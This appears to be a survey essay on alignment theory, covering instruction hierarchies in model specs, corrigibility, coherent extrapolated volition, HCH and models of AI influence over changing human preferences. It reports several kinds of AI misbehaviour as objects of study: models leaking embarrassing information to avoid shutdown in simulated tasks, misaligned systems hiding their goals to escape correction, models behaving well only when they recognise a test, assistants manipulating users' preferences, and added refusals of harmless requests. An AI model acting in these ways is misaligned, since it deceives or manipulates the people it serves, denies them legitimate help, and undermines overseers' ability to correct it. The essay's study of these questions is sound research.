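OpenAI calls its ranking a chain of command. In the December 2025 Model Spec, the top level contains rules that nobody can override in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers (OpenAI's word for operators), instructions from users, and default guidelines that developers and users can change. Text in a web page, file or tool output has no authority by default. If a restaurant's website contains an instruction to order the largest portion, Alice's assistant should treat it as information about the website.

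Both companies rank instructions by the role of whoever gives them, which does little to settle a conflict between two instructions from the same person. OpenAI's usual rule is that a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. Alice would get her fast food if that rule were applied mechanically. If the app's maker had limited it to healthy meals, that instruction would outrank hers.

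Both documents limit deference because someone with a legitimate role can still ask for something harmful. Anthropic distinguishes refusing an order from resisting control. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, or try to escape shutdown or retraining. Separate provisions cover unwell users and stolen models.

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) offer some evidence that training on such a document can affect behaviour. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's constitution, then used these to train small add-ons for models of up to 8 billion parameters. In simulated tasks where a model could leak embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid shutdown, the add-ons eliminated almost all leaks, and did so more reliably than a summary of the constitution in the model's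 instructions. The main version also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. Because the training drew on the whole constitution, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from its provisions on authority.

### The risk of a bad principal

The main objection to this view is that an obedient system passes on its principal's errors and vices. It speeds up a careless principal's careless work, and it keeps giving a cruel principal capable help when a human assistant might quit. Harms largely accepts this. He thinks developers should abandon his strategy if they can't find a principal who is wise, benevolent and able to resist corruption. Finding one is a political problem that a better training method won't solve.

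Defenders reply that nobody can yet verify an AI system's values, so if a system does not obey people, they have to take its judgement on trust. Soares and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals has an incentive to hide them until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* makes the case by considering what goals the first dangerous AI would have after successive stages of training, beginning with predicting text and then answering questions. If those stages leave it with goals that nobody intended, people can repair them only if it lets them. Anthropic similarly justifies its own rules on the grounds that even if a model is right and knows it, its overseers may not have the evidence to tell it apart from one that is confidently wrong.

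This is a good argument for a system that accepts shutdown and retraining. It is a much weaker argument for carrying out every order, because a model that refuses to help with a crime can still let its principal retrain it. Anthropic's distinction between refusing and resisting seems to keep most of the safety benefit while avoiding some of the harm. Harms would answer that a model trained to refuse on ethical grounds has values to defend, and may in time resist retraining as well. That claim can be tested, but the results would be hard to interpret. Lowet and Kurzeja caution that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

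The reply also justifies obedience only until people can check a system's values. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules of corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so anyone who wants to give a system more independence will have to decide how long a period of good behaviour is enough.

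## The human as someone to be idealised

Harms would guard against a bad principal by choosing a wise one. A third view in alignment theory is that no living person is reliable enough, however carefully chosen. On this view, a system should aim at people's *idealised preferences*, meaning what they would want if they knew more, had more time and thought more clearly.

### Human safety problems

In December 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai published several posts on what he called human safety problems. Machine-learning systems often fail under distributional shift, when their circumstances differ from those in their training. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to produce a wrong answer, such as a subtly altered photograph. Wei Dai saw no reason to think human values were free of either fault. People's moral instincts come from a narrow range of situations,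 and outside that range they may give answers that are close to random.

He gave the example of someone who finds that a game on her very powerful computer has evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. She must decide whether she may shut it down, and whether it matters if she saves it first, if she ever means to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Leaving it running could also be a mistake, because if the creatures don't matter, she is wasting resources that could do some good elsewhere.

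Even a helpful AI could give people power or new experiences faster than their moral development can follow. If a user asked her assistant to find out what she enjoys most, it might in effect search for whatever she is least able to resist. If she asked it for moral arguments, it might sincerely offer one that was very persuasive but wrong.

Other people's AIs might deliberately manipulate Alice. Wei Dai thinks attack is easier than defence because a manipulator can check whether the target has accepted the belief or taken the profitable action, so a system can easily learn to manipulate. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to do that. Alice could cut off all outside contact, but she would also lose the conversations that improve her views.

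All this rests on an analogy, and researchers disagree about how well it holds. People can reason explicitly and notice when they are confused, and this ability has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but he doubted that this would protect people from a much more powerful persuader. Both can be wrong in the same direction, and he suggested that cults and Nazism show that human persuaders can already overcome this check. Some critics trust reflection less than instinct, because people usually come to support killing a class of people through a grand theory and object to it from gut feeling. If these critics are right, more reflection could make some people's values worse.

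Wei Dai proposed relying on idealised humans. One version of an idealised human is a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain, living in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment with other people for company. The AI's final goal would refer to the views these people would settle on after reflection. Running the simulation would take too much computing power, so the designers would give the AI a hint that, for now, it can serve this goal by learning from actual people. If something later corrupted the actual people, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out the idealised views directly.

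That last step conflicts with the view that the human's authority should settle the matter. If a system can decide that its principals are corrupt and disregard them, they may be unable to correct it.

It is also doubtful whether people in a sheltered environment could judge hardships they had never experienced. Defenders answer that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement. The shelter would let them wait until they were ready for it.

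### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is much older. It begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, and uses *extrapolation* to mean the process of working this out from facts about Fred.

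He proposes that a superintelligent AI should begin by extrapolating the volition of humanity as a whole. His definition has several clauses, which ask what people would want under these conditions:

- They "knew more". This corrects factual errors such as Fred's.
- They "thought faster". With another week's thought, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might see a much simpler way.
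- They "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but really acts out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his decision, so the killing is not part of his volition.
- They "had grown up farther together". People develop their views in company, so the extrapolation should include their influence on one another.

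The remaining clauses tell the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and agree, and to let those wishes determine how the extrapolation should work. Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

Yudkowsky also describes three reasons for caution. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. *Spread* is how unpredictable her extrapolated wishes are, and *muddle* is how far they contradict each other. As these increase, the AI should become reluctant to push people towards an outcome much sooner than it becomes reluctant to prevent one. If people's far-future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, that may be a poor reason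 to fill everyone's life with cheesecake. It is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the essay, he makes his rules about agreement provisional, because requiring too much agreement could make the programmers' first attempt hard to replace.

The purpose is to avoid building the programmers' moral errors into the future. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, imagines ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. If they had instead asked it to find out what they would want after learning and reflecting more, they could have avoided a mistake they couldn't yet see. People who disagree about morality might also agree on this method, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to run an experiment.

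Combining people's extrapolated wishes is a separate problem. One method has representatives of different views bargain, and lets a randomly chosen person decide everything if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to suffer, and that this outcome is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. For everyone else, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than no future at all. The 1% could therefore demand nearly everything in return for not doing harm. Thomas Cederborg made this criticism, and Yudkowsky accepted it in 2023. Arbital treats the whole proposal as far too difficult for a project's first advanced AI, which it says should carry out limited tasks instead.

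### Simulated and amplified judgement

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify an idealised target precisely. Roughly, his definition describes a particular person who has a powerful computer to help her and can deliberate for as long as she needs. The AI's goal is whatever she would eventually decide on. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the general idea as a utility function, a rule that scores possible worlds:

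U(w) = the person's verdict on world w after ideal reflection

The AI would choose the action with the highest expected score. The deliberation would take far too long to carry out, so the AI would have to reason about how it would end. An AI might become powerful enough to be dangerous before it could reason well about anything so abstract. Christiano claimed that maximising the score was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

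His later scheme, HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), replaces one very long deliberation with many short ones. A person has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the same machine, so in effect she consults copies of herself, who consult further copies. The researcher Beth Barnes explained HCH on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) as a model of what someone would answer with more thought and resources.

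Suppose Alice wants to know whether a diet is safe for her kidneys. She could ask one copy of herself what her test results mean and another which foods are high in potassium, and then combine the answers. If each copy works for one hour and asks ten further questions, a tree with four levels below Alice contains 11,111 hours of thought, or more than five working years. No copy works for longer than an hour, so none has much time to drift from Alice's present values. A related training method, iterated distillation and amplification, is designed to approximate this with real models. A person answers questions with a model's help, a new model learns to imitate the person and model working together, and the process repeats.

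However, the copies share Alice's blind spots, and an argument that fools her within an hour would probably fool every copy that read it. Some questions may also need years of immersion and be hard to divide among them. Wei Dai warned that several approaches to alignment could speed up some kinds of intellectual progress more than they speed up philosophy. That would be a serious weakness in a method for deciding what people ought to want.

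The proposals differ in how much of the person they change:

| Proposal | What improves | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai's idealised humans | Their surroundings and their protection from manipulation | The brains they start with |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Knowledge, thinking, self-control and social development | The population it starts from, which is everyone alive now, and the programmers' first rule for extrapolating |
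| Christiano's 2012 definition | Time and computing power | The choice of person and her starting values |
| HCH | The total amount of thinking | Her ordinary abilities, in every copy |

### Choosing the conditions

Someone has to choose the conditions under which the idealised person reflects, and that choice depends on values. Even "knew more" is less neutral than it sounds. Alice might want one diet after a week on a kidney ward and another after a month with friends who love cooking, though she would learn something true from each. Arbital concedes that terms such as "know more" seem value-laden.

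*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that designers cannot resolve conflicts between people's values by asking how they want to settle them, because the answers would express further values, about which people also disagree. Data about behaviour cannot show which procedure for idealising people is correct either. Alice's past orders, for example, are consistent with both of her imagined months.

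Yudkowsky accepts part of this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He answers that the programmers only need to make a satisfactory start, because the procedure can then be redesigned according to people's extrapolated wishes. He admits that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and says he would be content with any that made the world a nice place to live. But making the world a nice place to live is also a standard, and it has to come from somewhere other than the procedures it is used to judge.

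He also considers a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might catch a disastrous error in the program, but would also let people today veto moral progress. Someone from 1800 might have rejected the world of 2000 because it allowed interracial marriage. Without a judge, the programmers would have to trust a process whose result nobody had seen.

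### Where reflection leads

The outcome of reflection may also depend on how it proceeds. A blog post titled *CEV*, after the initials of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that people differ much more in their ideas of who they wish they were than in their practical, everyday thinking, so a system will find less agreement the further it extrapolates. The post therefore proposes reversing the order, first working out what humanity coherently wants now and then extrapolating from it. The two orders could give different answers, so choosing between them is another of the designer's value judgements.

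Wei Dai raises a related problem for corrigibility in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. Christiano's basin of attraction around corrigibility relies on a principal who wants the system's errors fixed. But if people can be wrong about their own values, she may have a distorted idea of hers and no wish to fix it. She may, for instance, avoid arguments against her beliefs or favour advisers who agree with her, and a corrigible AI would help her do both. Wei Dai concludes that such an AI is safe only if people who start with distorted values tend to move towards their true ones. If they do, a system that tries to learn human values directly would benefit from the same tendency, which weakens Christiano's case for preferring corrigibility.

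One reply to Wei Dai is that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. People are more often wrong about a particular moral question than about broad principles of learning and thinking, and good principles help them find their other mistakes. Another reply is that people might approve each small change at the time and end up content with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

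People today would object to that future, but they might also object to the choices of much wiser descendants, and it is hard to say how the two cases differ. One test, proposed in the same reply, is whether the changed humans could still survive as hunter-gatherers. This would rule out the electrodes, though many people would presumably dispute the standard.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* is more optimistic, arguing that a system designed to learn human values will converge on them if it starts close enough. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* extends the claim to quite crude starting approximations. These arguments mostly concern whether a machine would reach the target. The first paper defines that target as the decisions people would agree with if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, so it does not answer Wei Dai's worry that people's reflection might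 itself go wrong. That worry has received little attention. Wei Dai estimated that the equivalent of three people were working full time on how people should reason about philosophy, or about which values to want, in relation to AI risk, and he called this estimate generous.

### Advice from a stranger

Philosophers discussed a similar problem before alignment researchers did. In the 1980s Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. The idealised self is an adviser whom the actual person need not copy. A fully informed Alice would have no use for a nutrition label, but she would want the actual Alice to read it.

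David Sobel objected that full information would include knowing what very different lives feel like from the inside, and that one person may be unable to hold all of that in mind because living one life can change how she would experience another. Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority, because if learning everything would change Alice's character, it is unclear why the resulting person's wishes should determine what is good for Alice as she is.

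*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. With enough education, the hunter-gatherer might come to care about the same things as the computer scientist, but he might have no interest in help becoming that person.

Sobel also suggested that the adviser might find the actual person's life so poor compared with its own that it would recommend death. A reader commenting on Arbital's page proposes limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then regard her as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how she could improve her situation. This makes the advice less alarming, but it doesn't answer Rosati's objection, because a person can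 change beyond recognition through learning within her reach.

### Correcting plain errors

Many of these difficulties concern the end of a long process of reflection, and a system can correct plain errors without completing that process. It can tell Fred that the diamond is in box B without a theory of the ideal Fred. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent utility function fits these choices, but a helper could still offer her all three toppings together, or let her pick and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Giving a vegetarian pepperoni because she would enjoy the taste most would not be helping her.

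*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests a modest form of idealisation that a training method could use. People may answer more accurately when asked whether they prefer A or B in light of a particular argument than when simply asked which they prefer. This can improve the judgement of an actual person, who can still reject the argument, but a persuasive bad argument could make her answer worse.

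*Position* proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. Yudkowsky's idealised people would already have accuracy and competence, and developers can test a system for both today. But the two approaches could conflict over honesty. If idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, a system following extrapolated volition would deceive people, while one that met the minimum standard would not. *Position* would leave people free to disagree about everything above the minimum. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent end point, and its target is many people and organisations pursuing different goals.

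These proposals still rest on value judgements, such as ruling out well-meant deception, but they make fewer of them, and people can examine and revise those judgements without predicting where moral progress will end. The proposals therefore seem a sounder basis for present-day systems than a complete ideal that nobody can compute.

Partial correction doesn't settle what to do when the person isn't missing any facts. If Alice doesn't know how much salt is in a burger, her assistant can tell her. If she still wants the burger after hearing this, Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were would favour her earlier resolve to eat well. But he also says that a human helper should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and should accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He makes an exception for a genie powerful enough to grant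 a lethal wish, since he sees little moral difference between killing Fred that way and shooting him. Eating a burger is far less serious, so the rule for friends seems to fit better here, but Alice asked her assistant in advance not to follow that rule.

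## The human as someone whose preferences change

Inferred preferences, current orders and idealised wishes all give an assistant a target that does not depend on what the assistant does. According to a fourth view in alignment theory, people form many of their preferences by interacting with other people, tools and AI systems. The assistant then has no fixed target, because its own behaviour helps shape what the person wants.

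Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran defend the view that people's preferences change in *Constructive Alignment*, drawing on a long tradition in psychology and economics. Someone who learns to cook with an assistant's help, for example, develops her preferences from the recipes it suggests and the meals that turn out well, rather than starting with a ranking of every possible dish. People may also express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Finding out how much AI systems change people in practice requires measurement.

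If Alice's preferences change only because she learns something, the assistant can aim at her informed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this does not work when preferences change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformation in how someone lives. If Alice slowly loses interest in cooking, or adopts a religious diet, her new preferences are not better informed than her old ones, so the assistant needs some other reason to follow one set over the other.

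### A reward function for each cognitive state

Carroll and colleagues put this problem into mathematical form. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, extends the standard model of decisions made in steps. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. A *cognitive state*, θ, is everything in a person that affects how she evaluates an outcome at a given time, such as beliefs, mood and preferences.
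- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person gives to that step when she is in cognitive state θ.

In the assistance game, the human's preferences, θ, stay fixed. In a model where preferences change, the system's actions can alter θ, so the same action can receive different scores before and after the change.

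The model refers to cognitive states instead of preferences because methods that learn from feedback also pick up hunger, moods and false beliefs, and cannot reliably separate these from what a person values. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given time as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her then. Researchers who ran the method on the same person 80 years apart would expect to get two different functions. There may be no single true function behind them, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover one if it exists.

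Each reward function also scores steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice can have a view today about what her assistant should do on an evening when she is tired and wants fries. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step, including those at which she is no longer in θ.

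Sometimes one policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, and the system can follow it. If no such policy exists, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which cognitive state to use when evaluating policies.

A designer who includes θ in the description of the world and uses one large reward function still faces this decision, because he has to say how that function scores a step that Alice likes in one state and hates in another. Carroll and colleagues prove that once he has chosen a rule for scoring whole histories, whatever the rule, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, provided that the system keeps a record of what has happened.

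### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows:

| Bob's cognitive state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

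The natural Bob's scores imply that the system should never show him this material, even if he already believes it, while the influenced Bob's scores imply that it should always show it, even if he has recovered. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

One plausible answer, called *real-time reward*, is to let Bob score each step by his preferences at the time, since he is the one living through it. If the system does nothing for H steps, it scores 10H. If it shows conspiracy theories at every step, the first scores −100 and each later one scores 100, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but showing conspiracy theories scores higher over three (100 to 30). So whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead, it does best by converting Bob against his initial wishes. Recommender systems that use reinforcement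 learning to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's cognitive state when he clicks.

A defender of real-time reward could say that −100 is too mild if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, a first score below −800 would protect him. But then the natural Bob is adjusting his score to cancel the influenced Bob's future enjoyment, as a voter might exaggerate to get his way. The influenced Bob could respond by raising his scores, and the natural Bob could lower his again, without end. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which philosophers and economists dispute.

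Most people would probably side with the natural Bob, but a second example makes it hard to turn that intuition into a rule. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates nudges when she is tired. Once she has energy, she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores and the effects of the two actions are identical to those in Bob's case. Yet many people would say the energised Diana represents her better, though others would call the nudges paternalistic. If the right answers for Bob and Diana differ, no rule based only on the scores and the effects of actions can get both right. It would also need information about how each change comes about and what it consists of.

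### The reluctant poet

A designer could instead use Bob's initial reward function for every step. If Bob starts in his natural state, converting him loses 100 points at each step, so the system does not convert him.

However, this works only because he starts in the right state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer measures his preferences, the system will keep him one, and if he loses interest, it will draw him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Remeasuring his preferences every few months might not help, because by then he may ask to stay as he is.

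A system scored only by someone's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he does become a poet, he will hate the life.

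Under the initial reward function, the assistant should persuade Derek to become a poet and keep him at it indefinitely. Once he is living that life, Derek scores every step at −10, for a total of −1,000 after 100 steps. The assistant doesn't take this harm into account, because its objective counts only the ambitious Derek's scores. His preferences change as a side effect of the assistant giving him what he first wanted.

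The ambitious Derek may not be mistaken. He never expected poetry to make him happy, and people do put up with misery for work they believe in. But Derek has stopped believing in poetry, and it seems wrong for an assistant to hold him to an ambition he no longer has.

### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Several depend on a baseline called *inaction*, which is what would happen if the system always did nothing. They count a system as influencing someone if her cognitive states develop differently than they would have under inaction.

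| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, as she is then | Rewards the system for making her easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in her first preferences, and can still change her for the worse, as with Derek |
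| Natural shifts reward | The person's at each step, as she would have been under inaction | Gives up on helping her develop beyond that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but only policies that leave her natural development unchanged are allowed | Rules out good influence along with bad, often leaving only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, applied to the next step only | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
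| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and serving it can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation she could reach, each with a veto over anything worse than inaction | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people. It favours converting Bob even when the system plans only a single step. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, his preferences change and he scores that step at 100. If it does nothing, his preferences stay the same and he scores the step at 10. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for chatbots resembles this objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it. They classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward.

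The objectives can't easily be ranked. Under real-time reward, the system converts Bob but leaves Derek alone, while under natural shifts reward it does the opposite. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD protect both men without the designer choosing the right self by hand. They do this by having the system do nothing, and they also leave Diana sedentary.

Carroll and colleagues invented these examples and chose the numbers. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they give no evidence of how often a real system would fail in the same way.

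### Shortening the planning horizon

Bob is safe from a system that plans only two steps ahead, so designers might try to prevent manipulation by keeping the planning horizon short. This prevents some manipulation, because a system cannot learn a strategy that takes more steps than it plans for, and it has no reason to accept an early loss if the benefits arrive after the horizon.

But a short horizon can also make a system overlook the later harm from influencing users. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the next recommendations less. A system that plans one step ahead will choose the headline whenever the user still trusts it, while one that plans further ahead may learn that honest recommendations bring more reward over time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon might also let a recommender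 learn to make people addicted, which takes too long for a system with a short horizon to learn.

A more general proof about real-time reward covers simple problems in which the person has two cognitive states, actions have predictable effects, and she can never return to her first state after leaving it. If she gives higher average scores after the change than the system could ever earn without it, changing her is optimal when the horizon is long enough.

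In other problems, influence pays only at intermediate horizons. In one of their constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence costs 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the scores become negative. The totals are:

| Steps planned | Influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

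Influence is the better policy only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A designer who tested this system at 5 steps and at 20 would see no problem, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was safe at 10.

### When every self must approve

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD" in the name) if every reachable reward function gives it at least as high an expected total as inaction:

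EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy would be better by one reward function without being worse by another. This rule is appealing because it allows some welcome influence, such as when people use tutors and therapists in order to change. An AI tutor could change a student as long as the student would not have preferred, either before or after the change, to do without the tutor.

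The veto is strong enough to block an action taken only once. Over ten steps, the natural Bob gives inaction a total of 100. A single conspiracy theory reduces that to 90 − 100 = −10, so he vetoes it. Diana's scores are the same, so the tired Diana vetoes a single nudge, even though the energised Diana would value it at 200 points more than doing nothing. When the veto rules out every useful action, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to build the system at all.

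Inaction is not always neutral either. When Alice asks for fast food, the Alice who made the resolution vetoes the order, so the assistant does nothing. No burger arrives, and the earlier Alice gets what she wanted because not ordering counts as inaction. For some systems, it is hard to say what inaction would be. A recommender has to show something, and in their clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

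The rule can also approve influence that looks harmful. In another of their examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one short of his target. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. The policy passes because drinking two units is better than drinking one under every one of his possible reward functions. Yet his own daily score falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target. Each reward function assumes a fixed level of anxiety, so none of them includes a penalty for becoming more anxious. Carroll and colleagues list this outcome as hard to assess. They suggest that future models let reward functions score the change from one cognitive state to another, which would allow the man to object to being made anxious.

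They conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Norms for the role of assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from what makes someone good at helping, and propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role instead of with a person's preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. The assistant would still learn what its user prefers, but as information about how to help her. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, since raters judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful.

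In their account, a good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. If she faces a hard choice between options that cannot be compared, it helps her understand them without taking a side. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. It leaves room for those values to change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting her. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

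This handles Bob and Derek better than any of the eight objectives. A good assistant would not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if he would enjoy being one afterwards, because the method is manipulative. It could tell Derek what a poet's life is like, help him if he decided to try it, and help him leave if he came to hate it. Neither answer requires adding up the scores of a person's past, present and future selves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to that approach, partly because nobody knows how to weight those selves, and partly because it overlooks what makes them one person.

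Alice's case is harder because the norm that values can outrank immediate requests supports her resolution, while respect for her autonomy supports her order. To apply these norms, the assistant has to know whether her values have changed and, if so, whether the change was acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that assistants should allow "normatively acceptable" kinds of change, but leave society to decide which kinds qualify. The public, rather than the designer, then has to choose between a person's earlier and later selves.

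The agreed standard may be an improvement. Suppose it said that a user could cancel a standing instruction only after a day's delay. Alice would know the rule before she made her request, and people could criticise and change it. But for that day, the rule would give the earlier Alice authority over the later one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. If talks fail, they suggest that each side could run its own version, provided the system barely affects outsiders. Otherwise, developers could use the norms that the parties would hypothetically accept. Separate versions would not help the two Alices, because they share one dinner. A hypothetical bargain might work, but its terms would depend on what each Alice could expect without an agreement, which someone would have to decide first. Public standards can also shift as people use AI systems,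 so a society might come to accept kinds of influence that it would once have rejected.

### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran propose regulating the process by which preferences change. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable, so they think a system should aim to influence people responsibly rather than try to be neutral. Their 2026 workshop paper sketches a mathematical framework and reports no experiments.

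In their model, a person's preferences come in layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of her identity, and abstract values. The model tracks her beliefs separately. It also separates what the system does from how it presents information and options, because designers and institutions usually control the presentation. The system tries to maximise an estimate of her well-being over the whole period, within limits that Kanwal and Tran call *meta-preferences*:

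- **Inner coherence**: conflict between the layers of her preferences stays below a set amount.
- **Reflective endorsement**: at the end of the period, she is not too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence**: her preferences stay close to where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity**: the factual errors behind her preferences do not grow, on average.
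- **Empowerment under uncertainty**: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this one.

Epistemic integrity can distinguish cases that the eight objectives score alike. Bob's scores are identical to Diana's, but the conspiracy theories would presumably give him false beliefs, whereas a nudge to exercise would not mislead her. A model that tracks beliefs can therefore protect Bob and still let the trainer nudge Diana. It helps less with Derek, who already accepts that poetry may not make him happy, or with Alice, who may know what is in the burger.

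The other limits again raise the question of which self has authority. Reflective endorsement depends on the person's preferences at the end, so it shares the weakness of final reward. If an assistant soothed away Alice's worries about her health, she would endorse the result. Inner coherence doesn't protect her either. The conflict between her wish for fries and her wish to be healthy shrinks whether the assistant helps her resist the fries or persuades her to stop caring about her health. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works long hours to support a family until the work undermines that commitment. They suggest that the work goal should give way, which is sensible but gives the deeper layer authority over the shallower one.

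Bounded influence is the most direct limit on manipulation. At each time t, it measures the distance, Δ(t), between her average preferences under the system and under the baseline. The system must satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max, for every t

Suppose an assistant raises Alice's liking for vegetables by 0.1 on some scale, and the change lasts 52 weeks. If the system measures it weekly, the change uses 5.2 of the budget, B. A new liking for gambling of the same size and duration would use the same amount, so the formula restricts lasting benefits as tightly as lasting harm. As written, the second condition limits how far her preferences can be from the baseline at any moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change.

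Much depends on the baseline, which could be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, what a human tutor would do. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. If Alice were already addicted to gambling, a system that kept her preferences close to that baseline would help keep her addicted.

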